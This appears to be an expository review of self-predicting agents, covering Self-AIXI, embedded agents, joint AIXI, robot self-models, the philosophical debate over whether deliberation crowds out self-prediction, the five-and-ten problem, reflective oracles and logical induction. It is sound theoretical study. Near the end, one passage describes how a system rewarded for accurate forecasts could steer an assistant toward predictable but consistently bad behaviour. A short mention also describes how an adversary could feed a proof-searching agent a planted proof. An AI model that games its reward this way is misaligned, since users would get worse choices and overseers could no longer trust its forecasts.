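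Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, avoids this search by predicting its own later actions. Besides the weights on environments, it keeps a weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ on each policy $\pi$ that it might be following. It updates these weights as it observes its own actions, and its forecast of its next action is the mixture

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

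The formula for the value of an action is the same as AIXI's except that an average over the agent's predicted actions replaces the maximum:

$$Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q^{\zeta}(hae,a')\Big].$$

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}$. It optimises only the present action and relies on a forecast of its own behaviour for its later actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

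An agent that looks only one action ahead can still come to behave like a long-range planner. The best available action is at least as good as the average over the actions it was expected to take:

$$\max_a Q^{\zeta}(h,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q^{\zeta}(h,a).$$

Each choice is therefore at least as good as the behaviour Self-AIXI forecast. The choice becomes part of the history, so Self-AIXI learns to predict such improvements, and its next choice improves on the better forecast. Suppose it is halfway through a project that it expected to abandon. Finishing is worth 10 and abandoning is worth −5, so it finishes. It then predicts finishing with higher probability, and the next time someone offers it a project, starting looks more valuable. Planning one step ahead with a forecast that already reflects one-step planning amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating this extends the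 horizon further.

Reinforcement learning systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games, use a related method. They search a limited number of moves ahead and train a network to predict the moves the search selects. Catt and colleagues also compared small approximations of the two ideal agents, AIXI and Self-AIXI. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

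### What the convergence result requires

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from optimal behaviour, judged by its own beliefs about the environment, disappears over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h)-V^{\pi_S}(h)\big]\to0.$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of acting optimally from history $h$ onwards and $V^{\pi_S}$ is the value of continuing as Self-AIXI. The proof requires that the class of environments contain the true one, that the class of policies contain Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the agent be "sensible off-policy", a condition on what happens after actions it wouldn't normally take.

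The second requirement is circular. Self-AIXI's policy depends on its forecast, which depends on the class of policies. Adding its policy to the class changes the forecast, which may change the policy to one outside the class. Researchers call this the grain-of-truth problem, and Catt and colleagues left it open. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* applies a known solution, the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some borderline cases. With this oracle, the class can contain agents that reason about the class.

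The third requirement is harder to justify, but a version of the project example shows why it matters. Suppose someone repeatedly offers Self-AIXI the same project, and its class contains only two policies, both of which decline every offer. If a project had somehow begun, the first policy would abandon it and the second would finish it. Self-AIXI gives the first a weight of 90% and the second 10%, so it values starting at −3.5 and declines. But if a project had begun, it would have compared 10 for finishing with −5 for abandoning, and finished. The class therefore contains its true policy, which is the second one. Declining is equally likely under both policies, so it never changes their weights, and Self-AIXI keeps declining projects that it would always finish.

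The sensible off-policy condition rules out this case. It limits how much larger the shortfall from optimal behaviour may be after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent is expected to take. In the example, the agent never starts, and the shortfall just after starting is too large to meet the condition. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a closely related condition fails for agents whose beliefs cover all computable possibilities, which are the agents the theory is mainly meant to describe.

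Kim and Lee (2026) also consider the original assumptions unjustified, and in *A Model-Free Universal AI* they replace the third with random exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI chooses at random with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. They prove that it eventually comes close to optimal behaviour in the true environment if its classes contain that environment and its own policy.

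If $\tau$ is 10% in the project example, the agent takes the option it considers worse 5% of the time. It therefore starts about one project in twenty by accident and has a 95% chance of finishing it. If the two policies in its class make the same random errors, a single finished project raises the weight of the finishing policy from 10% to 68% and the forecast of finishing from 14% to 66%. Starting is then worth about 4.9, so the agent starts the next project deliberately. But it still abandons 5% of its projects at random, so Kim and Lee can prove only that it gets close to optimal. Random actions can also be dangerous where some mistakes are permanent.

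Kim and Lee's main proposal, AIQI, learns to predict the total reward that follows each action. It has no separate model of its environment or forecast of its own actions, so its later behaviour affects the prediction only implicitly. If another agent produced the history it learns from, AIQI learns how valuable each action is when that agent acts afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that it can then fail to become even nearly optimal in environments where AIXI would succeed. An assistant that judges its options from a previous version's record could make a similar mistake.

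### Agents inside the world they model

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions affect only the weights on policies, and its percepts affect only the weights on environments. Meulemans and colleagues instead give an agent a single set of beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted average of all universes, $\rho$, then splits into two parts:

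- $\rho(a\mid h)$, the self-model, predicts the agent's next action.
- $\rho(e\mid h,a)$, the environment model, predicts the percept that follows it.

After each action, the agent updates the weight of every universe by

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

A universe that predicted the action gains weight, and this can change what the agent expects from the world, including from other agents.

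Self-prediction matters when an agent interacts with copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 30% to a universe where both players cooperate, 30% to one where both defect, and 40% to one where each acts independently at random. If it cooperates, it can rule out the universe where both defect and halve the weight of the random one, where it had only a 50% chance of cooperating. After rescaling, the universe where both cooperate has a weight of 60% and the random one 40%, so cooperating is worth $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth $0.6\times1+0.4\times2=1.4$, so the agent cooperates. An agent that treated the other player's choice as unrelated to its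 own would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating and defect, because defecting would be worth 2 and cooperating only 1.

Here the agent's choice is evidence about what the other player does but does not cause it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count such evidence, and Meulemans and colleagues side with those who say it should. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations justifies assuming these connections between agents, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

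An agent can have a self-model without using it to plan. Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agent plans its whole future optimally, as AIXI does, and ignores its self-model when choosing actions. They also define an agent that needs less computation. It optimises its next $k$ actions and uses the self-model to predict what comes after them. With $k=1$, this agent resembles Self-AIXI and can get stuck in the same way. With $k=2$, it chooses both whether to start the project and whether to finish it, so it calculates that starting is worth 10 and starts. A longer project would need a larger $k$. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents whose horizon keeps growing no longer need the off-policy condition.

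If the class of universes contains the true one, these agents learn over time to predict both their own actions and their percepts accurately. This guarantee covers only the history that actually happens. An agent that wrongly believes departing from its habits would lead to disaster may never depart from them, and so never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues point out that embedding could make this worse, because the agent might also take the departure as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. They prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look optimal to the agent that follows it.

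### Joint AIXI

The simplest way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Hutter's overview of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, already mentions this idea. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses the resulting agent, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies one universal predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then plans optimally using the predicted percepts.

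Joint AIXI's predictor considers only sequences that programs of a certain kind can generate, and joint AIXI's planning is too hard for any of those programs to reproduce. Its beliefs therefore exclude the process that produces its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat these actions as if an opponent had chosen them, to find out how badly the predictions could fail.

Joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment. Suppose each percept just repeats the agent's last action, a rule that a person would see after a few steps. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. The environment mixture in ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't predict the actions and always keeps some weight on the copying rule.

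The universal predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them at each step to add up to 1 lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open. Joint AIXI's failure is also a worst case, because the agent might never choose the harmful sequences of actions. Nobody has shown whether it learns to behave well when it chooses for itself. Reflective oracles avoid the difficulty by letting the agent's hypotheses describe its actions, but they don't make the agent practical to run.

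### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers have built physical machines that plan with a self-model. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It repeated three steps:

1. It made a movement and recorded what its sensors measured, such as how far its body tilted.
2. It searched for several simulated bodies that would have produced the same measurements.
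3. It chose the next movement by finding one on which those simulated bodies disagreed, since the result would rule some of them out.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to search in simulation for a way of walking, then tried it on the real body. The researchers later removed part of one leg. The robot's measurements no longer matched its model, so it repeated the process, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and found a different gait.

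Later robots needed less prior information about their bodies. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson trained a neural network on a robot arm's random movements and used it to plan how to pick up and place objects. When they replaced a part of the arm with a deformed one, the robot updated the model from a small amount of new data. A 2022 system by Boyuan Chen and colleagues learned from camera images which points in space a robot arm would occupy in a given position. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson described robots that learn their shape and movement from video taken by a single ordinary camera.

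A robot can also recover from damage without finding out what is wrong. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a map of thousands of ways to walk. After damage, the real robot tried promising gaits from different parts of the map, using the results to choose each next one. It usually found a working gait in under two minutes. A detailed self-model may be more useful when a damaged robot must do many different tasks, because the robot can use the same model to plan each one.

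These robots' models predict how the body will move if the motors receive certain commands, but not which commands the robot will send. In the notation for embedded agents, a body model is part of $\rho(e\mid h,a)$, even though the body belongs to the robot. A robot with an exact model of its legs could still plan badly if it wrongly assumed that it would follow its plan to the end.

### World models and self-models in language agents

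Language agents have the same division. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, separates an agent's policy from a world model, which maps states and actions to later states. The team used data from more than ten million recorded interactions to train language models as world models in seven settings, including web search, a computer terminal and Android phones. Given the history and an agent's next action, such a model writes out what the environment would return, such as the error message from a failed program.

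The team argues that an agent able to predict the environment's response before it acts can in principle do at least as well as one that can't. This is plausible for a single action, but a world model takes actions as input, so it can't predict which actions the agent will take. In the project example, the model could correctly predict the results of both finishing and abandoning, but a planner that assumed it would finish and then abandoned nine projects in ten would still lose 3.5 on average.

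To simulate a plan of forty steps, software must supply both an action and an observation at each step. It could use the actions in the plan, which assumes that the agent will follow it. It could ask the agent in advance what it would do, but such self-reports barely predicted agents' behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. Or it could run the agent's policy in the simulated environment and record its actions, which comes closest to Self-AIXI's calculation. This doesn't require an accurate self-report, but if the simulated terminal never returns a confusing error, the simulation won't show that the agent gives up when it gets one.

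A language model can also serve as its own self-model. Meulemans and colleagues compare their embedded agents to language models, which can learn to predict both actions and observations in recorded interactions. When software carries out whatever actions the model generates, the model's probabilities for its next action are the agent's policy. But when the software generates several candidate actions and picks the one with the best simulated result, the probabilities describe what the agent would do without that selection, and may understate its capability or persistence. Self-AIXI's forecast corrects this kind of gap by learning from the actions the agent takes. A language agent's developers could do the same by training the model on the selected actions, but that would change the agent's policy again, so they would have to keep updating the forecast.

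## Predicting a choice while making it

Self-AIXI predicts its later actions but takes whichever present action has the highest value, regardless of how likely it thought that action was. Some philosophers hold that any rational agent is in a similar position. They argue that while you are deciding between red and white wine, you can't rationally believe there is a 70% chance you will choose red. Isaac Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had already defended a version of it in 1977.

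The thesis concerns only the choice a person is making now. Other people may predict that choice, and Levi allows that the chooser can predict her own choices at other times. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak version, in which she can't be certain which option she will take, from a strong version, in which she has no probabilities for her options at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong version.

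### Betting on one's own act

Philosophers often measure a degree of belief, or credence, by bets. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, your betting rate for rain is 0.7, and on this view so is your credence. Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument roughly like this:

1. A credence is a betting rate, the highest acceptable price divided by the prize, and it is the same for small and large prizes.
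2. A bet on one's own act is worth buying whenever the net gain makes that act the best option.
3. The highest acceptable price therefore depends on how far the act falls short of the best option, and the betting rate changes with the prize.
4. So a chooser has no credences for her options.

Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 4, so she would normally do A. Someone then offers her a bet that pays 2 if she does B. If the bet is free, B is now worth 6 and she does B. If it costs $c$, buying it and doing B is worth $6-c$, while declining it and doing A is worth 5, so she should pay anything up to 1. Her betting rate for B is then 1/2, although she had no inclination to do B before the offer. For a prize of $S$ (at least 1), the most she should pay is $S-1$, and the rate is

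$$\frac{S-1}{S}=1-\frac1S,$$

which is 0 for a prize of 1, 0.5 for a prize of 2 and 0.9 for a prize of 10. These prices reveal that B is worth 1 less than A, but nothing about how likely she thought B was.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the better option instead. If the bet pays 2 when she does A, she can buy it, do A and be no worse off at any price up to 2. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1. His argument continues:

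1. If her credences are her betting rates, she is certain that she will do A.
2. An option that she is certain she won't take is not open to her.
3. So only the best options are open to her.
4. The rules of rational choice then never exclude an open option, and they have no work to do.
5. But these rules must sometimes exclude an open option.
6. So she should not have credences for her options.

Levi says that a chooser could have such credences, and he does not claim that they are contradictory. But he says they could not help to determine the expected value of anything, which he considers the purpose of a credence.

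Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't mention bets. The expected value of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A)=\sum_s P(s\mid A)\,u(A,s),$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world and $u$ is the value of the outcome. The formula contains the probability of each state given the act, but not the probability of the act. The chooser takes the act with the highest value however likely it is, so nobody could work out the probabilities of her acts from her choices or preferences. Spohn concludes that a model of her decision should leave them out.

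### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Rabinowicz accepts that a chooser has no betting rates for her present options, but concludes only that someone can have a credence without a matching betting rate. An offer that changes what someone will do can't measure what she believed beforehand. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. Rabinowicz adds that a bet on next week's dinner gives you a reason to order it, so Spohn's reasoning would also rule out credences about future acts, which Levi does not want.

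Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could in principle measure these credences. The chooser agrees to a price for a bet on A before she learns whether she must buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no new reason to do A or to avoid it. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she should agree only when the price divided by the prize equals her credence, because she would expect to lose as a buyer at a higher price and as a seller at a lower one. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side they will take, so the bet shows that these credences can be connected to betting but doesn't provide a practical test.

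Rabinowicz objects to Levi's first step on the grounds that someone can be willing to buy the bet and do A without being willing to buy the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she won't want to accelerate. Levi answers that buying the bet and doing A is a single option under the chooser's control, which rules out such doubts. He seems right, but then the price the chooser accepts reflects the value of the combined option, and it is unclear why it should also measure a belief.

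Hájek's objection is more damaging. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may not know which option is the rational one. Someone who hasn't worked out that A is worth 5 and B is worth 4 can be sure she will take the better option and still think A and B equally likely to be better. An ideal agent who saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek also points out that people can be certain they won't do something they are able to do.

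He argues that the strong thesis would also rule out some credences about things other than his own choice. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have a credence that his wife will worry, because that would give him a credence that he will go to Iraq.

Spohn claims that these credences are useless, but Rabinowicz suggests that they can save effort, because a chooser can spend less time on unattractive options that she is unlikely to take. Some decision theories also need them, such as Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which defines $P(s\mid A)$ as $P(s\text{ and }A)/P(A)$ and so requires a probability for the act. This second reply is limited, because one can treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek himself prefers to do.

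The philosopher James Joyce accepts part of the thesis, that the likelihood of an act is never a reason to perform it, but he thinks credences about one's own decisions help cause action. As an act comes to look better, the chooser becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. This would be wishful thinking if the belief did not make itself true. Because it does, Joyce says, a free agent may set aside her earlier evidence about what she was likely to do.

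### What counts as a credence

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce calls a strengthening intention a kind of belief, while Levi, like Frank Ramsey before him, reserves "belief" for states that respond to evidence in the ordinary way. Joyce and Levi both think that a person making up her mind does not settle the matter by studying her past choices.

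Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain this agreement by transparency, which means that we answer questions about our own minds by looking at the world. In their example, a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If her second question is instead whether you expect to order toast today, it only repeats the first, because you answer both by deciding.

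Hájek objected that credences would have to vanish when deliberation begins, although the chooser has learned nothing new. Liu and Price reply that such gaps in credence are common. For example, a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it may have found new evidence and still be thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, but she has not yet reached a new one.

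They grant that the thesis fails under some definitions of its terms. A phone in your pocket could predict your toast order from your past orders while you make up your mind. Whether you then have a credence about your order depends on whether the phone is part of you. Similarly, a developer can run a predictor alongside an agent's planner, so the thesis may be true of the planner but false of the whole system.

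Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), criticises Hájek for using examples, such as the choice of wine, in which acting on a decision is easy. She borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will run, she ignores her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Yet people can't do without difficult resolutions, such as marriage vows.

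Vavova compares this runner with one who will certainly train but has only a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her own persistence like a lottery, because it is up to her, and treating it that way could make her give up. She shouldn't ignore the statistics either. A smoker who ignores the statistics on quitting may try to quit without the support that most people need. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She suggests that the first runner might have more confidence than the 30% supports, or treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, but she doesn't develop either idea in detail.

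Levi could reply that the runner would fail through later choices, which his thesis allows her to predict. Explaining the difference between the two runners may not require special credences either. If training with a friend would raise the first runner's chance from 30% to 60%, an ordinary conditional forecast gives her a reason to find one, whereas nothing she does now will improve the lottery odds. This doesn't settle whether she can sincerely resolve to do something she thinks she has a 60% chance of doing.

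### Forecasts that change the act

Joyce says that the reasoning "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always fallacious. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* challenges this with the example of Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. A prediction that he will do A gives him a good reason not to do it.

Let $g(p)$ be the chance that an agent acts after it receives a forecast of $p$. As with an agent that reads its own record, the forecast is accurate only if

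$$g(p^*)=p^*,$$

which makes $p^*$ a fixed point of $g$. Take a mildly contrary agent with $g(p)=0.9-0.6p$. A forecast of 90% makes it act 36% of the time, and a forecast of 36% makes it act about 68% of the time. The accurate forecast is $0.9/1.6$, or about 56%.

Any continuous $g$ has at least one fixed point. Let $h(p)=g(p)-p$. Since $g$ is a probability,

$$h(0)=g(0)\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(1)=g(1)-1\le0.$$

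A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point, and the forecast is accurate at that point.

Bob's $g$ is discontinuous. He refuses to act if the forecast is 50% or more and acts otherwise, so $g$ jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals $p$. A yes-or-no forecast also fails, because "yes" makes him refuse and "no" makes him act. In the blog post, a machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its forecasts, but no amount of information about him would let it predict him accurately if he did. The post compares this to the halting problem. No program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, because one could write a program that runs any such checker on itself and does the opposite of the checker's prediction. If Bob forecasts his own choices, he must sometimes fail either to predict himself or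 to defy the prediction.

If the probability of Bob making the predicted choice fell continuously from 100% to 0% as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%, a forecast of 50% would be accurate, but Bob would have to choose at random when he received it.

Some choices push an agent towards balanced credences about what it will do. In the puzzle "Death in Damascus", a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in the city named by a reliable prediction of where he will go. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius have modelled deliberation as a series of such adjustments, which continues until the chooser's credences about her own acts stop changing. If the two cities are otherwise alike, the man's credences balance at 50% each. Credences about one's own options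 are useful in these models because deliberation consists largely of revising them.

A function $g$ can also have several fixed points. Suppose an assistant reads a forecast of how often it will give way to users who push back, and tends to conform to it, with

$$g(p)=3p^2-2p^3.$$

This equals $p$ at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the forecast is that it will never give way, it never does, and if the forecast is that it always will, it always does. Each forecast brings about the outcome it predicts, so both are perfectly accurate and accuracy can't determine which one to issue, although users would much prefer the first. The value 1/2 is unstable. A forecast of 60% leads to a rate of about 65%, and if that rate becomes the next forecast, the rate rises again, continuing towards 100%.

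A system rewarded for accurate forecasts would have an incentive to use a forecast's influence on the choice it predicts. At a fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability $p$ of the choice, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0, the best possible score, for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The reward therefore favours making the assistant predictable, even if its choices become consistently bad. Finetuning a model on its own measured behaviour can create a related feedback loop.

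### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong by proving what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes agents that judge an option by searching for proofs of what would follow if their own program selected it. The advantage is that nobody has to tell such an agent where it is in the world. If the world contains copies of its program, some proof will identify them and account for their choices.

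*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how predicting a choice while making it can fail in a trivial choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that has proved it will not take the $10 can therefore prove that taking it would yield $10, nothing, or anything else.

Their example agent knows its own program and the rule that it gets whatever bill it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields one amount and taking the $10 yields another. If it finds a proof in which the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Then:

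1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. The agent's logical system can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that a system which proves this about a statement also proves the statement:

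$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P,$$

where $\Box$ means "it is provable that".

5. So $P$ is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The logic contains no mistake. $P$ is true, but only because the agent takes the $5, and it takes the $5 because it has proved $P$. More thinking doesn't help, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an adversary could exploit this weakness by giving such an agent a proof of this kind.

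Agents that use probabilities have a related difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is $0/0$, which is undefined. If the agent occasionally acted at random, this probability would be defined, but the agent would learn what happens when it takes the $10 only from accidents, which may turn out differently from deliberate choices.

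One remedy for the logical version is to make the agent more like Bob, so that if it finds a proof that it will take one bill, it immediately takes the other. If the logical system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. Step 1 of the argument also fails, since the system can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the agent will never find such a proof. The drawback is that the agent can't prove what it will do before it decides. This is close to the weak thesis that a chooser can't be certain of her choice while making it, except that here the designer has built in the uncertainty.

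### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the reflective oracle, the device that solves Self-AIXI's grain-of-truth problem. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, it answers whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability above $p$. Its answer $O$ must satisfy

$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

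A program could ask the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always return 0, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Neither answer is false, because "yes" means only that the probability is at least 1/2 and "no" that it is at most 1/2. Randomizing the answers removes the jump that left Bob without a fixed point.

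Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently. An agent can use it to choose. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. It asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375.$$

This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. The method still works when the payoffs depend on other agents that use the same oracle. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. If both could predict each other exactly, whoever was about to lose would switch. With the oracle, both choose heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing.

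Such a balance is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always reach one. They also prove that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers must choose the same side of the road, both will drive on the left under one oracle and on the right under another. The drivers' predictions are correct in either case, so the choice of oracle determines the outcome.

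No ordinary program can answer every question that the oracle can. Even with an oracle, an agent can find an exact probability only by checking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues note that this search converges only in the limit. The method also avoids the five-and-ten problem by assumption, because Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a model that specifies what would happen after each action, including the ones it won't take. The proof-searching agent had to work this out itself.

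### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that computers could run in principle, though far too slowly to be useful. It assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, before it can prove or disprove them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

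Logical induction suits an agent that is still deliberating, because the agent's choice is the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. As Hájek pointed out against Levi, such an agent can be sure that it will choose the best option without knowing which option that is. A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. It avoids contradiction on statements that amount to "my probability for this statement is below 1/2" because its probabilities for successive versions of the statement approach 1/2.

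It also trusts its later conclusions. If $P_n(\varphi)$ is its probability for a statement $\varphi$ on day $n$, and $m$ is a later day, then over time

$$P_n(\varphi)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[P_m(\varphi)\big].$$

If an agent expects that, after more thinking, it will on average be 70% confident that it will take the $10, it should therefore be about 70% confident now. Philosophers usually defend this principle for beliefs that change with new observations, and Hájek argues that the crowding-out thesis violates it. Here the principle also covers beliefs that change with further thinking.

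The reasoner can't always trust its later beliefs. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "tomorrow I will give $\varphi$ a probability below 1/2". If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's probability will be 1/2 or more, it would know that $\varphi$ is false, so adopting that probability would be a mistake. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The reasoner can defer to a future probability that is clearly above some threshold, but it can't condition on which side of the threshold a borderline value falls.

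The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't ensure that the reasoner's forecast of any particular choice is accurate. They also don't provide a way to evaluate an option the agent never takes. If the agent always takes the $5, it can learn to predict this with near certainty and still have almost no evidence about what would happen if it took the $10.
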